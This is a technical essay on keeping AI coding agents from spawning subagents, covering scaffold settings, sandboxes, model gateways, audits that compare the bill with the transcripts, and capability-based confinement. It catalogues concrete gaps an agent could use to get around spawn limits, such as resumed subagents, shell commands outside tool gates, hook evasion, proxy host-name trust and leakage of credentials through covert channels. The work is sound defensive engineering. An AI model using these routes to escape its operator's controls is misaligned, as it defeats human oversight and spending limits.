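Under a shared count, parents take up places while they wait for their children, which can block new subagents from starting. Suppose six subagents hold all six places and each tries to start another to check its work. The scaffold refuses all six calls, and the subagents have to do the checking themselves. If it queued the calls instead, all six could wait forever, since a place becomes free only when one of them finishes. Claude Code avoids this by returning an error with an instruction not to retry. Per-parent limits cause less of this blocking, which may be one reason to choose them,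 but they allow the total to grow much faster.

A cap on simultaneous subagents does not limit how many an agent starts over time. If each subagent takes five minutes, an agent with a cap of six can run 72 an hour, or 576 in an eight-hour day. Anthropic states that it sets no limit on the total in Claude Code, and OpenAI states the same for the Responses API. An operator worried about the bill should therefore limit spending. OpenAI's sample settings file includes a budget for tokens, the units of text that models process, but the feature is still under development and off by default.

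A session-wide cap also covers only one session, and Claude Code can run many independent sessions in parallel, each with its own count. To limit the total across sessions, the operator needs a cap at a point they all share, such as the account or gateway through which they reach the model.

### Settings that do less than they appear to

Claude Code's cap of 20 concurrent subagents has documented exceptions. Claude Code does not check for a free place when it resumes a finished subagent, so resumed subagents can push the number running above 20. The cap does not apply to sessions in ultracode mode, and agents in workflows and agent teams have separate limits. To make 20 a firm maximum, an operator would have to turn these features off and prevent resumption, or enforce another limit at a lower layer of the system.

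A turn limit has a similar weakness. An operator can set a maximum number of turns for a subagent, but the main agent can resume the subagent after it reaches that maximum, so the setting doesn't limit the total work the subagent does.

The rules on subagent types are easier to misread. If an operator lists `Agent(worker, researcher)` among a main agent's tools, Claude Code lets that agent start only those two types. In a subagent's definition, the same entry gives the subagent the Agent tool, but Claude Code ignores the names in parentheses. A reviewer subagent whose definition includes `Agent(verifier)` can therefore start other types too, as long as it has not reached the depth limit, although someone reading the file would reasonably conclude that it can start only verifiers.

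An operator can close this gap by leaving Agent out of the reviewer's tools. If the reviewer needs verifiers, the operator can instead deny the unwanted types in the permission settings, which subagents inherit. Unlike a complete ban on the Agent tool, a list of denied types doesn't cover types added later, a weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

Leaving Agent out also works only if the subagent's definition lists its tools. Without a list, the subagent inherits every tool available to subagents, including Agent until the depth limit is reached. A misspelled field name can have the same result, because Claude Code ignores fields it does not recognise and shows no error. Recent versions record the mistake in a debug log, but the operator has to start the program in debug mode and look for it. The simplest check is to ask the subagent to spawn another subagent and confirm that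 the attempt fails.

Anthropic says that leaving the tool out means the agent "can't spawn any subagents with the Agent tool", but Claude Code has other features that start agents, including workflows, agent teams and skills that run in a subagent. Claude Code denies ordinary subagents the tools for running workflows and scheduling a later wake-up, even if their definitions list them. Forks are exempt and keep whatever tools their parent has. An operator who wants a spawn ban that covers all of Claude Code's features must therefore deny each feature separately, starting with the main agent.

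### The shell is outside this gate

Even if an operator closes all of these routes, the scaffold controls only the tools it offers. This limit is easy to overlook. For example, one of Anthropic's sample definitions describes a "safe-researcher" subagent with three tools for reading and searching files, plus Bash, which is a shell. Anthropic says this subagent cannot edit or write files. It does lack the dedicated editing tools, but it can still write files with ordinary shell commands unless a permission rule or sandbox stops them. Similarly, an agent without the spawn tool may still be able to start a model-driven program from the shell.

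Turning off delegation in OpenAI's Agents API likewise removes the tools for creating and directing subagents, but it leaves in place any environment for running commands that the programmer has given the agent.

Claude Code lets operators attach a script, called a hook, that examines each shell command before it runs. Anthropic's example is meant to allow only database queries that read data, and it blocks any command containing one of seven words, such as DELETE or UPDATE. An operator could write a similar hook for commands that start agents, but it would miss a program that starts an agent if the command running that program contained none of the blocked words. On macOS and Linux, the hook blocks nothing if the operator forgets to make the script executable. A reference monitor should instead refuse the command whenever the check cannot run.

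Claude Code applies a stricter rule in one narrow case, when a subagent works in its own copy of a project. It refuses a Bash command unless it can verify from the command's text that any use of git, the version control program, stays inside that copy. An operator could restrict spawning in the same way by allowing only a short list of known commands, such as the one that runs the tests. This would block many ways of spawning agents, but it would also block some harmless commands.

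It would still not be enough for the example agent, because the tests run code that the agent has just edited. The operator also needs a control below the shell, in the operating system, or at the service that supplies the model.

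## Sandboxes and control of access to the model

The scaffold cannot control a program that the shell starts, but the program still needs the operating system to open any file or make any connection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating-system controls because they cover every process in a sandbox, however it started. The operating system cannot recognise a subagent, but it can block the files and connections a subagent needs.

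### The four needs of a subagent

| Need | What it might be for the example agent | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A process that runs the loop | A second copy of the scaffold, or a short script | Nothing sends requests or carries out tool calls |
| Access to a model | A network connection to the hosting company | The loop gets no replies |
| A credential | The key to the operator's account | The company rejects the requests |
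| A path for instructions and results | A shared file, or a command's input and output | The subagent has no task, or its work never reaches the agent |

Withholding any one of these stops the subagent, as long as nothing else can supply it. The path is the hardest to withhold, because the agent needs the project folder to repair code and shares that folder with every program it starts.

It is also difficult to enforce a ban on subagents by controlling processes. Anthropic describes each agent run by its software development kit as a long-lived process with a shell, a working directory and session files. But a subagent does not have to be a new process, since a test that is already running can send requests to a model. It does not have to run on the operator's machine either, because some companies host the whole agent loop.

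The scaffold needs the model and the credential, but editing files and running tests usually requires neither, so the operator can keep both away from the agent's tools with little loss of function. A model running on the agent's own machine would need no credential, so the operator also has to keep model weights out of reach.

### What the operating system can block

Linux offers several separate controls, and most sandboxes combine them. Namespaces, which containers rely on, give a group of processes its own view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network. Anthropic notes that even looking up another machine's address fails in a container with no network. Child processes start in their parent's namespaces. However, a namespace does not restrict what a program does with the things it can see. *Sandboxing*, from the code editor Zed, explains that Zed blocks its agent's commands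 from opening local sockets, which are connections to other programs on the same machine, because some of those programs could run commands outside the sandbox.

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something such as open a file or start another program. A system-call filter accepts or rejects each request based on its type and immediate arguments, and child processes inherit the filter. The filter cannot read the memory that an argument points to, which is where programs put file names and network addresses. It can therefore block all new connections but cannot allow one website and block another. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

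*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) adds a supervisor that runs outside the sandbox. When a program tries to open a connection, the kernel pauses the call. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program cannot change the address after the check.

Landlock, another Linux control, lets a program give up rights for itself and everything it later starts. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules for folders and network ports. A process can add up to 16 layers of restrictions but can never remove one. The rules do not affect files that the process opened beforehand. The network rules cover only port numbers, not destinations. Almost all secure websites use port 443, so Landlock alone cannot allow a documentation site while blocking a company that hosts models.

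A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. Any process the agent starts in the microVM stays there. Anthropic describes a setup in which the microVM's only link to outside networks is a proxy on the host, which forwards permitted requests. The host controls that traffic but generally cannot tell which program in the microVM produced it.

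Stronger isolation takes longer to start. Wang and Zheng list startup times of about 6 milliseconds for their own sandbox, 100 for the microVM system Firecracker and 300 for Docker containers. An agent that ran 30 commands a minute, each in a new Docker container, would wait 9 seconds of every minute for containers to start. Keeping one container for the whole task avoids most of this delay. NVIDIA considers the overhead of virtualization modest compared with the time model calls take.

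The last control is an outbound network allowlist, which lets the sandbox reach only certain hosts. Anthropic's sandbox software sends all traffic through a proxy that applies the list, and any connection that skips the proxy fails. Child processes cannot avoid the proxy because they share the same restricted network. By default, though, the proxy relies on the host name the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach an unlisted host. The operator can close this gap with a proxy that decrypts and checks each request.

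An allowlist also fails as a spawn ban if it includes the company that hosts the model. An operator might add that company because the scaffold needs it, but then every script in the same sandbox can reach it too. None of these controls can show which agent asked for a connection. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes attaching an identifier to each agent action and passing it down to the operating system, so that an investigator can match the agent's record to the operating system's.

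### Why a ban on new processes breaks the shell

A ban on all new processes would stop a second scaffold from starting, and Linux can enforce such a ban. Its process number controller caps the number of processes in a group, and no subgroup can exceed its parent group's cap. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* gives an example with a limit of two. The shell counts as one process, so it cannot run a command that needs two more, one to print a line of text and another to receive it through a pipe. With a limit of one, the shell cannot start even the program that prints the line.

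A cap on the number of processes protects the machine from runaway programs, but it does not limit the number of subagents. Ordinary work can require many processes, because most shell commands are separate programs and many start others. To run the tests, for example, the shell starts a test runner, which may start a compiler or several workers. A cap of 50 processes would probably be enough for many projects, but it would also allow dozens of scaffolds. A single process can also run several model-driven loops at once.

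Checking program names does not solve the problem, since a program can have any name. Wang and Zheng use names only as a cue to tighten other rules. For example, an agent may need the network to install packages but not to run the tests, so the supervisor can withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the test runner starts.

### The model gateway

An operator can let the agent start ordinary programs freely if none of them can reach a model. A model gateway makes this possible because it holds the credentials for the model and every request has to pass through it.

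Several systems already keep credentials away from agents. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically on software projects, puts each agent in a container without secrets and keeps the model credential in a separate proxy (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026). *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar proxy for healthcare agents, and this proxy also limits the rate, destination and size of requests. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a commercial vault and found that agent code could complete authenticated calls without holding a reusable credential.

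Hiding the credential prevents the agent from using the account elsewhere, but it does not enforce a spawn ban. If code in the sandbox can call a model through the proxy, it can also run a subagent that way. To enforce the ban, the proxy also has to reject requests that do not come from an approved loop.

It can do this most reliably if the scaffold runs outside the sandbox. In the setups that Anthropic recommends for Claude Code, the scaffold runs inside, where shell commands may be able to use its connection to the model. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, separates the scaffold from the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an early version ran the agent's code in the same container as the credentials, and an attacker who obtained the credentials could "spawn fresh, unrestricted sessions" and delegate work to them. Anthropic moved the credentials out of the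 sandbox's reach instead of narrowing their rights, which would have relied on assumptions about what Claude could not do with them.

A spawn ban based on a gateway needs five conditions:

1. Only the gateway holds credentials for the model.
2. Only the scaffold can reach the gateway, and the sandbox has no route to it.
3. Each approved agent has its own session identity, which the gateway issues and records together with the agent's parent.
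4. Each identity has a quota of requests and tokens, and a limit on simultaneous requests.
5. The agent's tools can reach no other model, whether through another company, a website with a built-in assistant or weights on the disk.

Suppose the operator of the example agent allows no subagents. The gateway issues one identity and allows it 60 requests, one at a time. At each step of the loop, the scaffold sends the context under that identity, and the gateway adds the company's credential and forwards the request. The agent edits the code and runs the tests in the sandbox. If a test script tries to call a model, the connection fails, whatever the call is for. The agent could still start a second scaffold from the shell, but it would get no reply from the model.

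If the operator allowed two subagents, the scaffold would request a new identity for each, and the gateway would refuse a third request. The gateway therefore checks the scaffold's count independently. It can also cap the total across all of the operator's sessions.

A chatbot project is harder because its tests need a model. The operator could give the tests a separate identity and let them reach the gateway with a quota of ten short replies. The agent might use those replies to delegate work, and the gateway could not detect this, but the agent would get no more than ten. The quota replaces a ban that depends on the purpose of each request with a limit that the gateway can enforce by counting replies.

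The fifth condition is easy to overlook. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that a gateway for tool calls governs only what passes through it. The paper ranks three remedies from weakest to strongest: scanning the agent's settings for tools that avoid the gateway, making the gateway the network's only exit, and keeping all credentials on the gateway. A spawn ban needs the last two, because an agent might find a working credential in a project file or use a model that requires none. Docker's sandboxes give the agent a placeholder instead of the real credential, but Docker notes that if a program puts its own credential in an unencrypted request, the proxy does not remove it.

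The gateway also has to check the contents of each request. OpenAI's Responses API can manage subagents itself, so one permitted request might start several loops on OpenAI's side. To prevent this, an operator must have the gateway reject requests that turn this feature on.

All this makes the gateway a highly trusted component. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that such services handle every prompt and reply in readable form, and that an agent cannot tell whether a reply came from the model company. The gateway should therefore be small enough to verify, as Anderson's standard for a reference monitor requires.

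### Comparing the bill with the transcripts

Each approved model call should leave two records, one at the gateway and one in the scaffold's transcript. If no hidden agent is using the gateway, the number of requests billed there equals the number of calls in the known transcripts.

Suppose the main agent's transcript shows 14 calls, an approved reviewer's shows 6, and the scaffold made one more to summarise the conversation, for a total of 21. If the gateway billed 24 requests, three have no known origin. The operator should match the requests one by one, because a missing record and an extra one would cancel out in the totals.

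Surplus requests at the gateway show that something used an approved identity outside the known loops. The cause might be a hidden subagent, but the scaffold may also have repeated a request after a network failure or lost part of its log. If the transcripts contain more calls than the gateway billed, some replies may have come from another model, which would mean the fifth condition has failed.

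The software for both halves of this check already exists. GitHub's proxy writes one record for every model call, with the model, the time and the number of tokens (GitHub, 2026). The agents' own logs came in different formats and could be incomplete. GitHub stores the proxy's records with the firewall's audit logs, separately from the agent's output. For the transcripts, Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes how Managed Agents keeps an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. The agent must also be unable to write to the transcripts, or it could add entries to cover extra calls.

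GitHub uses its records mainly to reduce costs. A daily audit flags unusual runs, such as one that makes 18 model calls instead of the usual 4. High counts can have innocent causes; one agent took 64 turns because a badly written sandbox rule blocked the command it needed, so it read the source code by hand. Matching requests to transcripts would not have raised an alarm in that case, since all 64 calls presumably belonged to a known agent.

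The check also misses work done within the known calls. An agent can plan a repair, write it and then review it as a critic in one conversation, and the bill will still match the transcript. This is not spawning by the definition of a subagent, because there is only one loop and one context. But an operator who wanted to limit how much work the agent could organise would need someone to read the transcript, because the number of calls would not show this work. The check also misses calls to models that the operator does not pay for, such as one behind another person's agent.

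### Children must not have weaker confinement

An operator who allows subagents needs a rule that no subagent may run under weaker confinement than its parent. For each kind of access, such as reading files, writing files and connecting to hosts, a subagent may be allowed only what its parent is allowed. A reviewer subagent that can read files but not write them, and can browse the web, breaks this rule if its parent has no web access, even though the reviewer seems more limited. The parent could give it private data to send out.

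The operating system automatically applies a sandbox's restrictions to processes that start inside it. When an agent uses the spawn tool, however, the scaffold starts the subagent, often from outside the sandbox. A subagent started outside does not descend from any sandboxed process, so it inherits no restrictions. The scaffold therefore has to compare the subagent's restrictions with the parent agent's and refuse the spawn if the subagent's are weaker.

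In March 2026 OpenClaw began to reject any spawn that would give a sandboxed agent an unsandboxed child, according to GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026). Two GitLab advisories from the following week, *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) and *GHSA-9q36-67vc-rrwg* (2026), report that other ways of starting an agent lacked the same protection. A scaffold should therefore compare the parent's and child's sandboxing in one piece of code that every kind of spawn has to use.

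The rule applies to children an agent starts, not to arrangements the operator makes. Wang and Zheng let an operator divide a job into stages with different rights. The stage that reads untrusted web pages has no network access, and the stage with network access never receives those pages. The agent cannot change these rights, so the second stage may safely have access that the first lacks.

### Bugs and configuration errors

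A sandbox is only as reliable as the software underneath it. Containers, Landlock and system-call filters all depend on the host's kernel, and a flaw there could let a program escape. A microVM reduces this risk, but its own software can have bugs. GitHub acknowledges that if the firewall, the kernel or the hardware fails, the protections above it may fail as well. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks their sandbox is meant to stop.

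Configuration errors are probably more common. The simplest is to run no sandbox at all. *SideKernel* (2026) suggests, partly on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents do not run one. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* note that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, while a new installation of Codex restricts where commands can write and blocks their network access.

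Some software also lets the agent keep running with a weaker sandbox or none. If the program that Zed uses for sandboxing on Linux is missing, Zed may run the command unconfined and show a warning. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever Landlock restrictions the installed version of Linux supports and skip the rest. This makes sense for software meant to provide some protection on every computer, but software enforcing a ban must not run the agent if a restriction the ban depends on is unavailable. Wang and Zheng's sandbox, for example, does not start if the kernel is too old.

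Many sandboxes cover only part of the agent. NVIDIA warns that hooks and tool servers (programs that give an agent extra tools) often run outside the sandbox. The code editor Zed confines the agent's terminal commands and web requests but not the editor's other features, some of which can run code from a project the agent has just edited. An operator can close this gap by putting the whole editor in the sandbox, or by reviewing the agent's changes before any program outside the sandbox uses them.

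An operator can test the most important restrictions directly by running a short script inside the sandbox that tries to contact the gateway, the model company and a few other providers. Every attempt should fail. The test is worth repeating after each update and from every tool that can run code. Putting the gateway on a separate machine limits the damage from errors that the test misses. An agent that escaped its sandbox might then obtain the scaffold's session identity and use up the remaining quota, but it would not get the credential that could start unlimited sessions elsewhere.

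## What capability-based operating systems prove about confinement

In a capability-based operating system, a new program can access only the resources it is given. A sandbox instead removes rights from a program that would otherwise have most of its user's. The capability design makes it possible to prove that a program will never gain access to a particular resource, whatever code it runs, which is the kind of guarantee a ban on spawning needs.

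### Names and capabilities

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives cp two file names. The user might name any file, so cp has to run with the user's rights to all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and gives cat the two open connections, which are all it needs. Unix still runs cat with all the user's rights. Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program has only because of the account it runs under.

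The open connections are close to being capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and carry the right to use it. Dennis and Van Horn described the idea in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. A program uses a capability by giving its position in the list, but cannot write entries itself.

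Miller and Shapiro build on this design in what they call the object-capability model. An object is anything with its own behaviour and state, such as a running program or a file. Objects affect one another only by sending messages, and an object can send a message only to an object it has a reference to. It can obtain a reference in four ways:

1. Initial conditions: it had the reference when the system started.
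2. Parenthood: when it creates an object, it receives the only reference to that object.
3. Endowment: its creator gave it some of the creator's own references at birth.
4. Introduction: another object, which has references to both, sends it a message containing the reference.

Miller and Shapiro summarise these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no connection at the start, they can never gain one.

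### Spawning as the use of a capability

Creating a program also takes a capability. In KeyKOS, an operating system that ran commercial services on IBM mainframes from 1983, capabilities are called keys and a running program is called a domain. Hardy (1985) explains in *KeyKOS Architecture* that a program normally gets a new domain from a domain creator, the only type of object that holds the key for making one. The new domain also needs storage from a bank and processor time from a meter. Meters form a tree, and the time a domain uses counts against every meter above its own, so a program can't get more processor time by dividing its work among children.

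For a spawn ban, the important creator object is one that starts a model-driven loop on request. A program that has no capability to such an object, and cannot obtain one, cannot use it to spawn a subagent. The right to create ordinary programs does not get around this, because a parent can give its children only references it already has. If the agent's shell cannot reach a model, neither can any process it starts.

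But a creator object may give the new program capabilities that the requesting program lacks. Shapiro (2006), in *fork, trivial confinement, constructor*, describes a text editor in EROS, a research system that rebuilt the KeyKOS design for ordinary PCs. The user can give the editor a directory of creator objects, and some of the programs they produce may have authority that the editor does not. So an operator has to check every creator object the agent can use, including those that seem unrelated to models.

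Suppose the example agent's scaffold runs outside the sandbox and has no spawn tool to offer the model. In the graph below, an arrow means "has a capability to", and Creator starts subagents.

```
Without a path to Creator

Scaffold → Shell, Creator
Shell    → Files, Tests
Tests    → Files
```

The arrows from Shell lead only to Files and Tests. None of these three has a capability to Creator, so none can use it or pass it on, and neither can any program they start. Only Scaffold can reach both Shell and Creator. The ban therefore depends on the scaffold's code never passing on its capability to Creator or using it at the model's request, regardless of what the model tries to do or what runs in the shell.

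Now suppose the project has a bug reporter, which can start a subagent to investigate a failed test.

```
With a path to Creator

Scaffold → Shell, Creator
Shell    → Files, Tests
Tests    → Files, Reporter
Reporter → Creator
```

A path now runs from Shell through Tests and Reporter to Creator. Whether the agent can spawn depends on how Reporter behaves.

| What Reporter does | What the agent gains |
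|---|---|
| Returns its capability to Creator in a reply | Permission: the agent can call Creator directly |
| Starts a subagent whose task comes from the bug report | Authority without permission: the agent can have subagents started by writing reports |
| Starts the same fixed check every night, whatever the reports contain | Neither |

A program's authority includes both what it has permission to do directly and what it can bring about through others. Miller and Shapiro point out that the arrows alone can reliably rule out an effect or show that it might be possible. To rule out an effect that the arrows leave possible, the operator has to examine Reporter's code or remove the arrow from Tests to Reporter.

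### Whether a right can leak

The arrows in a graph of five objects are easy to follow, but the graph of a real system changes constantly as programs create objects and pass on rights. Designers therefore wanted a procedure to determine in advance whether a right could ever reach the wrong program.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a system as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a program, each column is an object, and each cell lists that program's rights to that object. The system's designer writes the commands that change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if so, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys rows and columns. In one example, a process named Sam creates two files, Code and Data. Sam then uses a command that lets owners share their files to give another process, Joe, the right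 to execute Code and read Data.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a right can leak to a program that lacks it. The commands can use the table as the memory of a simulated computer and leak a right exactly when the simulated program halts. A general test for leaks would therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

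The result still allows a particular system to be proved safe. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which every command performs a single operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected the proof of how hard this case is in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Miller and Shapiro note that at least three real protection systems have decidable rules.

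In 1977 Lipton and Snyder published *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, which tests for leaks in the take-grant model in time proportional to the size of the graph. Bishop (1988), in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out the model's four rules:

- Take: a program with the take right over an object may copy any right that the object has.
- Grant: a program with the grant right over an object may give it any right that the program has.
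- Create: a program may create an object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a program may give up any of its rights.

If every object in the graph is an active program and all of them cooperate, a program can obtain a right if and only if a chain of take and grant arrows, each pointing in either direction, connects it to a program that has the right. Passive objects such as files complicate this condition because direction then matters in some places, but the test still takes linear time.

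It may seem odd that the direction of the arrows makes no difference. Suppose the scaffold has the take right over the agent, so that it can inspect it, while the agent has no right over the scaffold. The scaffold also has the right to use Creator, and it could pass that right to the agent in four steps:

1. The agent creates a mailbox and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. The scaffold takes from the agent the right to grant things to the mailbox.
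3. The scaffold grants the mailbox the right to use Creator.
4. The agent takes that right from the mailbox.

The second and third steps require the scaffold's cooperation. An operator who trusts the scaffold can instead ask whether the agent could steal the right, which Bishop defines as getting it without anyone who has it giving it away. This can also be tested in linear time. Here the agent can't steal the right, because nobody has or can get a take right over the scaffold.

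Both models let programs create an unlimited number of objects, but they differ in who writes the rules. In the access-matrix model, the designer may write any commands, including ones that together behave like a computer. Take-grant has four fixed rules, which are too simple for that. They are also too simple to make an exception for the right to spawn, so a program with the grant right can pass on everything it has, including that right.

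Bishop also describes a more flexible class of systems in which it is still decidable whether a leak can occur. In these systems, a child never has more rights than its parent, and two different types of program cannot each create the other, even through intermediaries. For example, if reviewers can start verifiers, verifiers cannot start reviewers. An operator who writes rules for subagents can choose rules this simple, so the 1976 result need not prevent the operator from checking for leaks.

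### How KeyKOS and EROS test a new program

The graph argument requires knowing which capabilities a program starts with. KeyKOS has a test for this, which *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues) explains with a version of Lampson's problem. One person owns a secret method, another owns secret data, and neither trusts the other. The method's owner puts the method in a factory, a trusted system object that produces running copies of a program. According to the patent *Computer security system* (Hardy, 1986), the owner then seals the factory and keeps only a key for requesting copies.

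Before using a copy, the owner of the data has a second, trusted factory check the keys the copy would start with. A read-only key is harmless because the program cannot send anything out through it. KeyKOS makes this reliable with sense keys. Any key that a program fetches through a sense key also allows no changes, so a chain of references never leads to something the program can alter.

A key to an outside object is a hole if it lacks this restriction. The program passes the test if it has no holes except those the data's owner permits. For example, a dishonest builder might include a key to the builder's storage so that copies of the program could save their users' data there. The second factory would detect the key and would not certify the program.

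The EROS counterpart of the factory is the constructor. Shapiro (2006), in *Constructor v. Trivial Confinment*, describes how a user could authorize holes without seeing what they are. As the developer installs capabilities, the constructor puts every hole into a bag. The user supplies a second bag of permitted capabilities, such as one to a trusted random number generator, and the constructor reports whether the second bag contains everything in the first. A patent kept the EROS developers from implementing this comparison, and Shapiro writes that they had no reason to regret leaving it out. They did implement the basic test for programs with no holes.

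Both tests check the program's initial capabilities, not its code. This is enough because a confined program can later gain capabilities only through the ones it started with and the ones its user gives it. The tests therefore suit programs whose behaviour nobody can predict from their code, as long as the user does not later give them a capability that breaks confinement.

The test also makes it safe to let an untrusted program start others. Shapiro (2005), in *setuid vs. EROS constructor*, imagines a read-only directory that contains only constructors whose programs are confined. A user could give the directory to a hostile program, because none of the programs it could start would give it more authority. An operator could supply compilers and test runners in the same way, and the agent could still use its shell normally.

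Shapiro (2021), in *Constructors vs. GNU*, argues that confinement cannot remove backdoors, adware or cryptominers from a program but makes them useless, because they need independent access to outside resources. The same applies to a second scaffold among a confined agent's files, although it could still waste the processor time and storage the operator allowed.

Shapiro and Weber tested this reasoning in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000) with a mathematical model of a broad class of capability systems that includes EROS. The model specifies which capabilities each object has and what each operation does. They proved that if the constructor's checks succeed at the start, no sequence of operations lets the confined program, or anything it creates, change an outside object except through a capability the user authorized.

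The theorem is about the design, so an error in the kernel's code could still break confinement. Shapiro (2004) states in lecture slides that the confinement mechanism was verified but the implementation was not, "and won't be".

### What the seL4 proofs add

In 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA published a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small capability-based kernel, behaves as its specification requires. A program in seL4 can create a thread only from unused memory for which it holds a capability, so a program that cannot get such a capability cannot create threads.

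*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell et al., 2011) starts from a policy that lists what each group of programs may change. It proves that no group can use the seL4 kernel to change anything else or to gain authority beyond the policy. The policy has to treat programs that can send each other capabilities as a single group. The take-grant model requires similar caution, because cooperating programs joined by take or grant arrows can share every right they have.

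Integrity limits what a program can change but not what it can learn. Murray and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, prove a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. A program in one partition of the system learns nothing about another partition unless the policy allows information to flow between them. Lampson's problem requires this stronger guarantee, which depends on several conditions:

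- The compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the kernel's few parts in assembly language must work correctly.
- The initial capabilities must match the policy.
- The partitions must take turns on a fixed schedule, so that one cannot affect when another runs.
- Devices must not interrupt the processor, apart from the timer, or write directly to memory.

The proof covers the contents of memory and registers but not how long operations take, which is its most important exclusion. Two programs that share a processor cache, the fast memory that keeps recently used data, can slow each other down by filling it. They could use these delays to signal to each other even if no capability connects them. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledged similar channels in KeyKOS, where a program might detect whether another had recently used a shared page of memory by measuring how long the page took to load.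 They expected other activity to obscure the signal, and suggested closing such channels by giving programs a virtual clock.

Timing channels threaten secrecy more than they threaten a spawn ban. A program can signal bits to a confined agent by slowing it down, but it cannot give the agent a capability to Creator this way, because the bits do not become an entry in the kernel's list of capabilities. The agent might still signal a request to a program that has that capability, so the ban also requires that no such program act on these signals.

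### Boebert's objection

For many years, computer scientists cited a 1984 paper by Boebert as proof that capability systems cannot confine programs. Boebert considered the star property, a rule from military computing which forbids a program that can read secrets from writing to less secret places. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, retell the argument with two memory areas, Low and High. In their example, a clerk program may read and write Low and write to High, while an analyst program may read both areas but write only to High.

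1. The clerk writes its own capability for writing to Low into Low.
2. The analyst, which may read Low, reads that capability and now has it too.
3. The analyst copies a secret from High into Low, where the clerk can read it.

Every step uses only rights that the programs legitimately have, so the system's rules allow the leak.

Miller and colleagues reply that the first step assumes a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. KeyKOS, EROS and nearly all other capability systems treat these as separate operations with separate rights. KeyKOS, for example, stores data only in pages and capabilities only in nodes. If no program may move capabilities between the two levels, the clerk can still send data up to the analyst, but the analyst never obtains the right to write to Low. They also cite a formal proof that any system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce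 both confinement and the star property.

Miller and Shapiro give another answer, using a small program they call a data diode. The diode accepts whole numbers from one side and lets the other side read them, but it passes no capabilities in either direction. Analysing the arrows alone cannot rule out that the diode passes on a capability, so one has to read its code to see that it does not.

Jerry Leichter complained that *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms with extensions to the model (quoted in a mailing-list post by Frantz, 2015). That is a reasonable complaint about the data diode, which somebody has to write and check, but not about the separation of data from capabilities, since KeyKOS was in commercial use before Boebert's paper appeared. Miller and Shapiro report that Boebert later called his own paper no more than "an offhand remark".

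### Credentials that are secret strings

Boebert's argument does work against systems in which capabilities are ordinary data. Miller and colleagues give the example of Amoeba, an operating system whose capabilities are strings of bits that anyone who learns them can use. Many internet credentials work the same way, including the keys that companies issue for access to their models and OAuth tokens, which let one online service act on a user's behalf at another. Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, classes OAuth tokens as "random opaque tokens".

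The object-capability model is not designed to restrict access to numbers. Miller and Shapiro describe access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", so the model does not prevent a program from working out somebody's private key.

| | Capability guarded by a kernel | Credential that is a secret string |
|---|---|---|
| What a program needs in order to use it | An entry in its own list, which only the kernel can write | The characters |
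| How another program can get it | Through a connection that may carry capabilities | Through anything that carries text or bits |
| What happens if its bits appear in a log | Nothing, since the bits alone give no access | Anyone who reads the log can use it |
| What a data diode does to it | Blocks it | Lets it through |

A covert channel that cannot carry a guarded capability could still carry a model credential. At one bit per second, sending a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes.

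An operator can avoid this problem by keeping the string in a model gateway and giving the scaffold only an open connection to the gateway. In Unix, a program refers to an open file or connection by a small number called a file descriptor. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. The kernel holds the connection, so another program can't use it just by learning the descriptor's number.

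This arrangement can fail in two ways. Programs can pass descriptors to each other through a Unix socket, and ordinary account permissions determine who may use the socket, so the operator has to keep such sockets out of the sandbox. A new process can also inherit its parent's open descriptors. The scaffold must therefore close its connection to the gateway in every process it starts for the agent, or the agent's test scripts could use the connection without having the credential.

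### When the confined program is a language model

The most important assumption behind the KeyKOS and EROS tests is that nobody needs to understand or trust the program. This still holds for a language model, because no text it produces can add an entry to a list that only the kernel can write.

But the model names things with strings, which brings back the problem with cp. *String processing errors* (Karp, 2026) discusses an operator who wants to allow access to everything in one folder. A file name from a language model can appear to refer to something inside the folder but actually refer to something outside it. If the scaffold opens the file with its own rights, the scaffold's ambient authority determines what the agent can reach.

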